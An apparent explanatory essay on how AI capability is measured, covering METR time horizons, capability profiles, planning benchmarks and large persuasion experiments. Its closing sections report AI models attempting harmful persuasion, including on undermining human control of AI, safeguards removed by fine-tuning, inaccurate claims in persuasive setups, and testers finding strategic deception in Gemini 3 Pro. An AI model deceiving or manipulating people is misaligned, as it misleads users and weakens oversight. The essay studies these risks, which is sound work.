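Even with a perfect general factor, it would be unclear what a given increase in it means. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no scale with equal units. Scores can therefore show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30, but on a benchmark, going from 10% to 20% may be trivial and going from 80% to 90% very hard, or the reverse.

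The ECI may not solve this. Its points look like equal steps, but Lewis points out that the distances between them come from the S-shaped curve Epoch assumes. With a slope of 1, that curve puts a model that scores 88% on a benchmark three units above one that scores 27%. Another curve could fit about as well and keep the models in the same order, but change the gaps between them.

METR's hours are real units, but they probably don't measure capability in equal steps. Lewis estimates that a gain of about six percentage points on the suite is enough to double a horizon. He suggests that this is because harder tasks take people exponentially longer, so a task that takes a hundred times as long may need only moderately more ability. If hours did measure capability in equal steps, the move from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, at about twelve, would be a larger advance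 than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic scale, it is an ordinary step, and the steeply rising curve becomes a straight line.

Lewis also doubts that the ECI and METR's chart independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024. Around then, new benchmarks focused on the kind of reasoning that new models were good at, and leading models moved from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones. If the new benchmarks and longer tasks separate models more sharply, both measures would show an acceleration even if ability grew steadily. He considers this explanation consistent with the data but far from proven.

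Even if a time horizon doesn't measure capability in equal units, it can be useful. People can use it to predict how often a model will succeed at tasks of a certain kind and length, and anyone can check the prediction. Many decisions also require knowing only which model is more capable, or whether a model passes a threshold, such as being able to complete a particular attack. Lewis accepts that scores can rank models, and thinks people can roughly rank the sizes of the gaps between them too. He recommends arguing about specific indicators, and considers economic ones the least bad summary because people care about money and jobs directly.

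On this reply, the horizon can still forecast performance on software tasks, but it can't be read as a measure of general ability. If an hour on the chart is not a unit of capability, a doubled horizon gives no reason to expect doubled persuasiveness, even if software ability and persuasiveness always rise together.

### Profiles instead of a single number

Several groups have scored abilities separately instead of choosing a single scale. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine abilities, each with five levels, the highest corresponding to human performance. The same year, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Krakauer summarises as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide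 this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. Lexin Zhou and colleagues, also in 2025, rated the demands of individual test questions on 18 scales. They then found the level of demand at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, much as METR does with the time tasks take humans.

| Measure | What it scores | Social abilities |
|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | Nine abilities, levels 1 to 5 | A separate scale for social interaction |
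| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities, added up to a percentage | Theory of mind, as a part of reasoning |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 kinds of demand, starting at level 0 | A separate scale for modelling other minds and social cognition |

Separate scores for each ability show weaknesses that an average hides. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that matters in any project lasting weeks. The OECD rated the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language but level 2 for social interaction.

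None of the three has a separate score for persuasion or deception. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, helps with both, but a model can answer questions about a character's false belief without being able to create one in a real person. Hendrycks and colleagues also place planning within reasoning, so even a total score of 100% would be little evidence of how well a system pursues a goal against people trying to stop it. Zhou and colleagues took their questions from existing benchmarks, so their social scale depends on which questions those benchmarks include.

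## Planning and judgement over long projects

People use "planning" for at least three abilities. Execution means carrying out many dependent steps without a mistake that ruins the result. Judgement means choosing what to do when feedback is slow, noisy or open to dispute. Strategy means anticipating how people or AI systems will respond to one's actions.

A company launching software needs execution, judgement and strategy. Its programmers have to connect hundreds of parts without breaking any, its managers choose features months before they know whether customers want them, and whoever sets the price has to guess whether a competitor will undercut it. Long engineering tasks test execution well and strategy hardly at all. They test judgement only partly, because the solver chooses an approach but the task's designers have already fixed the goal and the scoring.

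### Execution and the constant failure rate

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that task length seemed sensible to measure because AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a simple model in 2025. He assumed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, however much of the task it has already done. An agent that gets through two hours of work half the time then gets through the next two hours half the time as well, so it completes a four-hour task a quarter of the time. In general:

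p = 2^(−t/h)

The symbols mean the same as in METR's formula, and the 50% horizon, h, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. At the 80% horizon, 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, so t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The 80% horizon is therefore always about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's curve has no such fixed ratio, because its slope can vary. For a system with a two-hour horizon, the two formulas give these success rates:

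| Human time of the task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 96% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

Measured success rates fall more gently with task length than Ord's constant-failure-rate model predicts, so the 50% and 80% horizons are further apart. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder gave METR's estimate as 27. Under a constant failure rate, the log-odds of success fall by at least 0.69 with every doubling of task length, and by about 0.96 near the 50% point. In METR's fits, they typically fall by between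 0.54 and 0.69 per doubling.

One likely reason is that a suite mixes easy and hard kinds of work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Across the whole suite, its success rate is 80% for tasks of about 20 minutes and 50% for tasks of about 91 minutes. The 50% horizon is then 4.5 times the 80% horizon, within the range Kwa and colleagues found, even though each half follows Ord's formula exactly. A constant failure rate could therefore be roughly right within one kind of work and still fit the whole suite badly. Agents may also become less likely to fail as they progress, for example because the hardest decisions come early.

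Forecasts for long projects depend heavily on the choice of formula. If a system has a 16-hour horizon, a constant failure rate gives it about a 1 in 1,400 chance of completing a month's work (167 hours), while METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives it about 1 in 9. Neither number deserves much trust, since hardly any tasks are long enough to test them, and on a real project someone would usually check the work along the way.

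Many tasks probably contain a particular obstacle that the model can't get past, since repeated runs suggest that most failures are not random slips. GPT-5 had the same result on every run for roughly two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If failures were random, six runs of a task with a 50% success rate would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. If these obstacles occur at a constant rate, the success rate still falls exponentially with task length, because longer tasks contain more of them, but runs of the same task mostly have the same result.

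This complicates METR's early impression that agents lack endurance more than skill. A second attempt or more careful checking can fix a slip but won't supply a missing skill, but a time horizon counts both kinds of failure the same way.

### Judgement without an answer key

Lee points out that in ordinary workplaces, goals can change partway through a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. AI performance on such work is hard to measure partly because human performance on it is hard to judge. Cost is another obstacle. At METR's minimum rate of pay, a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

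AI companies also find judgement harder to train. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are harder to check. WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models had no external tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare.

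In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to test judgement more directly, partly by having models design AI evaluations. This is demanding because a good evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist cheating and separate weak models from strong ones, and running the code once isn't enough to confirm most of that.

Newsroom America reported the verdict that none of the designs was useful, but it also quotes METR as placing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article does not define the bar, but both statements could be true if it marks a competent attempt rather than an evaluation METR would use. Together they suggest that models improved noticeably in a year, but that the best designs were still of doubtful value to the people who would have used them.

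The graders worked for METR, which set the task, so their scores partly reflect what METR looks for in an evaluation. A rejection rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate for human work. In METR's earlier study of code, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that people had written.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) used similar material, a dataset of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Human ratings make it possible to score a model's judgement on questions with no agreed answer. But the scores measure agreement with the raters, so a model could lose points for noticing a flaw they all missed.

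Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Measuring a trend requires consistent grading from year to year, and expert graders may change their standards as they see better work.

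### The expenditure horizon

METR has also tried measuring in money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI achieves more, and above it the human does. METR developed the measure from a pattern in its earlier tests, where agents made cheap early gains and then fell behind as budgets grew.

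METR estimated the work behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

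The AI agents started from a record set in March 2026, when most of the easy gains were gone. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and on running the agent itself. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out, on closer checking, to be random variation. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

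A pass-or-fail task can't show this kind of levelling off. If an agent spends $500 to find a 1% speedup and then finds nothing more, it beats a person with a $500 budget, but a person with about $2,500 catches up. To keep improving, a researcher has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and whether a small gain is real. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He called one of GPT-5.5's optimisations the "coolest one", but described most of the others as adjustments to settings.

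The speedrun is only a partial test of judgement, because the goal never changes and a clock measures success. The human cost is also very uncertain, and an error in it would shift every horizon. METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also measured agents working alone, whereas researchers normally decide when to use an agent and when to stop it. METR sketched a curve for people and AI working together, which should beat either alone if people use the AI well. However, some of its earlier work found that people did worse with AI than without it.

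Some evidence suggests that newer models would do better. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, the player receives no instructions and has to discover the goal by experimenting. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Working out what to aim for is part of judgement, but these games respond immediately to every move, whereas a researcher may wait weeks to learn that an idea was bad.

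### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

Data from AI companies come closer to measuring both execution and judgement in real projects. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses them to argue that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the task length OpenAI's agents can handle on internal work, and 41 times as long as the figure for Google.

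Multiplying these ratios by Naam's internal horizons of 16 and 9 minutes gives benchmark horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. He inferred both benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than METR measurements, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. An error of five points would therefore double or halve the ratio. Both values also exceed the highest 80% horizon on his version of METR's chart, which is four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

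The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October provide a rough check on the internal figure for OpenAI. The horizons below come from drawing METR's curve through the two bands of task length at their geometric midpoints (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
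| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes matches Naam's, although he started from more detailed data and adjusted his figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Two bands are weak evidence, particularly for an 80% horizon far below both, but the calculation suggests 16 minutes is a reasonable summary of OpenAI's data. Google published results for only one period, so its data can't show a trend.

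Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The table shows how much this depends on the choice of 80%. Between March and October, the estimated 80% horizon grew by less than a third, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace of recent benchmark trends. OpenAI's agents improved substantially on long tasks, but the flatter curve kept the 80% horizon low. Researchers may also have given better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

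The ratio is smaller at 50%. If Naam's benchmark figure for OpenAI followed the usual pattern, the 50% horizon would be four to six times as long, or 35 to 53 hours. That is 16 to 24 times OpenAI's internal figure at 50%, instead of 33 times.

Most importantly, METR and OpenAI measure hours differently. METR counts the time of a skilled person who is new to the project, while OpenAI estimates how much human work a task from its own research involves. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than METR's times suggest. Correcting for the full factor of ten would reduce his ratios to about 3 and 4. A stricter standard of success could account for much of the remaining gap. In the earlier example based on METR's code study, human review shortened a two-hour horizon to 36 minutes, a factor of just over 3.

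The ratios of 33 and 41 combine different definitions of human time, different standards of success and an extrapolated benchmark score with whatever weakness in judgement remains. They therefore do not measure how wrong METR's chart is. Naam has stronger support for his practical point that nobody should hand a day of research to an AI just because its benchmark horizon is eight hours. His evidence does not show that the benchmark misreports success on its own tasks.

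AI agents can be very useful even when their success rate without help is low. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work if the researcher supplies much of the judgement by noticing the failures and deciding what to try next.

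### Strategy against rivals who respond

Strategy requires an opponent or partner with its own goals. Suppose two competing vending machines stand side by side, each drink costs the owner $1, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheaper. If both charge $2, they split the customers and each owner earns $50 a day. An owner who cuts the price to $1.80 earns $80 if the rival does nothing, but only $40 once the rival matches the cut. An owner who treats the rival's price as fixed therefore expects to earn $30 a day more by cutting the price, but ends up earning $10 less than before.

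METR's suite contains almost nothing like this. Witkin quotes an acknowledgement in the founding paper that none of its tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents. Even in the few tasks about withstanding an adversary, the solver never has to revise a plan because someone has figured it out.

Many of the simulated businesses that might fill this gap test other abilities. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee over many simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the human player. The comparison is weak because only one person played, and only once.

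In its worst Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing. Every model had runs that went off course, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. These were mostly failures of execution, although no single step was difficult. The simulated customers responded to prices according to a formula, so an agent could learn how they behaved without considering what they expected it to do. Vending-Bench Arena, a later version, comes closer to testing strategy because several agents run competing machines at the same location.

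Strategy games provide better evidence that this ability can develop separately from engineering. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so each has to predict who will keep their promises. Meta reported in 2022 that its system Cicero had played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

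Meta built Cicero only for Diplomacy, combining a language model with a separate planning algorithm that predicted the other players' moves. It was not a general agent and could not have worked through METR's programming tasks. GPT-3.5, from the same year, could complete programming tasks about 30 seconds long, according to Lee's account of METR's chart. A short engineering horizon therefore doesn't prove that a system is bad at strategy. Nor does Cicero's success show that general-purpose models are good at it, because much of Cicero's skill came from an algorithm designed for one game.

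Games also need a different scale. In chess and many online games, players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.00576 (R_A − R_B)

Here p is the probability that player A beats player B, leaving draws aside, and R_A and R_B are their ratings. A 200-point lead gives A about a 76% chance. The formula has the same shape as METR's, but the opponent's strength replaces the task's length. A rating earned against other AI systems may not carry over to people, who play differently and can learn a system's habits. The time a person needs to beat an opponent also isn't fixed, because a plan that wins in an hour against one player may never work against another.

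## Persuasion

METR's suites leave out persuasion. Social scientists can measure it by experimenting on people, and since 2025 several teams have run large experiments of this kind with AI. Current models are very good at persuading strangers in text, but the results can't be expressed as a time horizon.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how far they agree with a claim, for example that the minimum wage should rise, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to talk with a persuader or join a control group, which usually chats about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the claim again. If the average rating rises from 40 to 55 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 13 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes shifts that would have happened anyway. Random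 assignment makes the groups alike on average, so differences in politics or stubbornness are unlikely to explain a large effect.

People can change a stated opinion without giving anything up, so some experiments also measure an action. Researchers may pay participants a small bonus and ask how much of it they want to donate, or check whether they sign a real petition. They can also contact the same people weeks or months later to see whether the effect lasted.

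Asking people how persuasive a message seems is a poor substitute for measuring whether it persuades them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticised OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model, because the ratings rarely correlate with actual changes of mind.

### Why the result is not a time horizon

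METR's curve requires every attempt to be scored as a success or a failure, but persuasion is a matter of degree. Suppose one persuader moves each of ten listeners by 10 points, and another moves one listener by 100 points and the other nine not at all. Both have an average effect of 10 points. If success means a shift of at least 5 points, the first persuader succeeds every time and the second succeeds 10% of the time. If the threshold is 50 points, the first never succeeds and the second still succeeds 10% of the time. The threshold determines which persuader looks better, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

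The result also depends on the listener. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The effects differed by topic and country, and the researchers warn that results from one region may not apply in another.

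Human time is an even worse fit for persuasion. A programming task usually takes longer because it contains more work, but a canvasser may talk to someone for an hour because the listener is lonely or the canvasser is unskilled. Extra time can also make persuasion easier by giving the persuader more chances to answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Persuasion would therefore probably fail the test for new domains, which requires longer tasks to be harder for AI.

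### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders so far. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners, 295 human persuaders and 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments covered ten British political issues. The listeners, recruited and paid online, did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

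The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real listeners and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by providing information.

In the first two experiments, the AI moved listeners an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller. In the second experiment, debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what it would have written at key moments. Their effect was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's. The researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

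| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| AI with human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

With these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its usual advantage to the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasive effect.

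The experiment is good evidence that speed and length matter, because the researchers varied them directly. It is weaker evidence about the claims themselves, since longer messages differ from short ones in other ways. The setup may have exaggerated the AI's advantage, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

The third experiment tested 19 canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. They moved listeners by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI did.

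In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the same company competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the company had worked for between 2016 and 2023. Each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per listener and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

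Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the listeners again. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their opinions five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

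The researchers narrowed their conclusion when they revised the paper in November. In the June version, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), they claimed a win over "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". In the revision, they refer instead to the experts they tested and add "in text-based dialogue" to the title. This is fairer, because the experiments included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and every persuader was a stranger to the listener. A friend or a doctor might do much better than a canvasser, and so might someone speaking to the listener face to face.

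### What makes a model persuasive

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. It can separate the effects of scale, post-training and prompting, which usually change together from one model to the next. Scale is the computing power used in a model's initial training. Post-training is the further training that turns the raw model into an assistant or teaches it a particular skill. Prompting means giving the model instructions before the conversation.

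To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave a range of open-source models the same post-training. They also trained a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising one.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, across all models | +1.6 points | Higher in larger models with identical post-training |
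| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Reward model, with open-source models | +2.3 points | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | +2.3 points | For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% accurate instead of 78% with other instructions |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's changes in post-training probably explain the difference between them. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. The reward model added less to models that companies had already post-trained, about 0.6 points on average. Tailoring the conversation to the listener's views and background added about 0.4 points.

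Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the post-training and prompting changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the setup the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI moved listeners by 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to make facts up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Listeners provide little protection against such errors, since in the later experiments with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether listeners suspected lying.

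### Predicting persuasion from an engineering score

These results suggest some connection between engineering skill and persuasiveness. When post-training was identical, larger models were more persuasive, and larger models also tend to be better at programming. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the comparison with experts, and METR put its software horizon at about 12 hours. But that is only one model, and the relation between size and persuasiveness was much weaker among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods. For those models, ten times the computing power added an estimated 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

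A low engineering score is poor evidence that a model can't persuade. With the reward model, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Nobody would expect a model that small to match GPT-4o at long programming tasks. When *Science* published the study, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted Kobi Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models could be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. Part of the AI's advantage over people comes from writing quickly, which models could do long before they could complete hour-long software projects.

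A measure of one kind of persuasion may not even predict other kinds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05).

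With so few combinations, that correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so it does not prove that the two effects are unrelated. But when the same team compared eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the least effective way to get signatures. Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If the best strategy depends on the outcome sought, a test of programming is unlikely to show which models will be good at getting people to act.

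### Converting persuasion into human hours

One possible fix is to measure how long a professional would need to match the AI's results. Suppose a fundraiser on a shopping street raises an average of £5 per ten-minute conversation. If an AI raises £15 in a conversation with the same kind of person, its result equals three of the fundraiser's conversations, or 30 minutes of human work.

In the Save the Children experiment, one AI conversation had as much effect as 3.2 canvasser conversations. At the experiment's median length of ten minutes each, those 3.2 conversations would take about 32 minutes. If the AI's result stays fixed and the canvassers' effect varies across its confidence interval, the figure ranges from 18 minutes to nearly two and a half hours.

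This number measures productivity, which is useful for an employer deciding whether to replace fundraisers with AI. It does not measure the difficulty of what the AI can achieve, as other donors in the invented example show:

| Listener | Fundraiser, first conversation | AI, first conversation | AI's output in human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper who is open to giving | £5 | £15 | 30 minutes |
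| Shopper who dislikes the charity | £1 | £1 | 10 minutes |
| Wealthy donor who gives £10,000 after six months of meetings | £0 | £0 | Undefined |

The AI's 30-minute conversation with the first shopper doesn't show whether it could win over the third donor. That donor's donation depends on trust, and the fundraiser could not get the donation sooner by holding the same number of conversations with strangers. An AI that talks to a thousand shoppers for 30 minutes each does work that would take the fundraiser 500 hours, but it has completed a thousand short tasks rather than one long one.

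The exchange rate also depends on when researchers measure the result. In the experiments on opinions, the AI's immediate effect was about 1.8 times that of the human persuaders. Months later, the human effect was too close to zero for the ratio to be meaningful. An AI's rating in human hours could also rise simply because researchers compared it with a less skilled person.

A scale of difficulty would need some measure of how hard a listener is to persuade. Initial disagreement doesn't work straightforwardly as that measure, because people who disagree may look hardest to persuade but also have more room to move. In the most persuasive setup of the 2025 study, people who began by disagreeing moved by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 for everyone.

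### Willingness to persuade

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade and chose topics on which it would cooperate. The results therefore measure how well a model can persuade, not whether it would try if someone asked it to promote violence. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures this willingness with the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which covers 600 topics ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and serious crimes such as mass murder.

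The tested model tries to persuade another AI that plays a person who disagrees. A third AI then judges whether each reply attempts to persuade, with a separate check for refusals. Three researchers labelled a sample of replies, and the AI's judgments matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. Simulating the listener allows tests on topics that would be unethical to try on people, but it can't show whether anyone would have been convinced.

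Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On the most harmful ones, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 30% of the time and GPT-4o tried 59% of the time. GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with the same acts, so its safeguards were better at blocking help with a crime than attempts to persuade someone to commit one. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it tried to persuade on nearly all the harmful topics, so its earlier refusals to do so were not a sign of inability.

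Models' willingness to attempt harmful persuasion doesn't follow a steady trend as they improve. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the most harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on almost all of them. Changing Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning setting from low to high reduced its rate from about 90% to 25%, and an engineering score could not have predicted either this drop or the differences between models.

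Evaluations also have to measure willingness and success separately. Akbulut and colleagues counted how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques, which bypass or weaken the listener's reasoning. Using them more often did not consistently make the model more successful at changing beliefs or behaviour. A narrower limit of APE is that it explicitly tells the model to persuade. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model obeying such an instruction may behave differently from one that slowly builds a user's trust in pursuit of a hidden goal.

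### The sceptical case

Some researchers doubt that persuasive chatbots will change much outside the laboratory. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with videos of people making a political case. In the first, the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect, immediately and five weeks later. In the second, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds, and the advertisements were slightly ahead on one of the two measures.

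This result seems to contradict the experiments with debaters and canvassers, perhaps because the chatbots worked very differently. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen, build rapport and show compassion, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote almost that many in each message. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructions based on a similar style of canvassing worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The earlier result may therefore underestimate what a chatbot can do, and it is weak evidence about newer models.

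The stronger part of the sceptical case is about attention. A campaign has to reach people before it can persuade them, and experiments skip this step by paying participants. If a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 13 points, but only one in a hundred people it contacts talks to it, its average effect on the people it contacts is 0.13 points. An advert that moves its viewers by one point has a larger average effect, 0.3 points, if 30 in a hundred people watch it. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

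Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept this limit. Their participants' conversations with experts and AI on political issues typically lasted 14 minutes, and they doubt that many people would give a political argument that much attention without being paid. The effects also fade, which adds to the doubt because a campaign needs a change of opinion to last until the election. Both problems would matter less if people regularly discussed politics with a chatbot they already used. The experiments can't show how large the effect would then be, because researchers have yet to test whether repeated conversations maintain or increase a change of opinion.

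## Deception and covert action

A model's ability to deceive is how well it could mislead someone if it tried, and its propensity to deceive is how often it tries. The danger depends on both. Suppose model A attempts a deception in one of every 1,000 tasks and succeeds in half of its attempts, while model B does so in one of every 50 and succeeds in a tenth. A succeeds once in 2,000 tasks and B once in 500, so B deceives people four times as often even though it is much worse at it.

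Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, looked somewhat like model B. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could affect users in rare situations but thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at understanding its situation or acting unnoticed.

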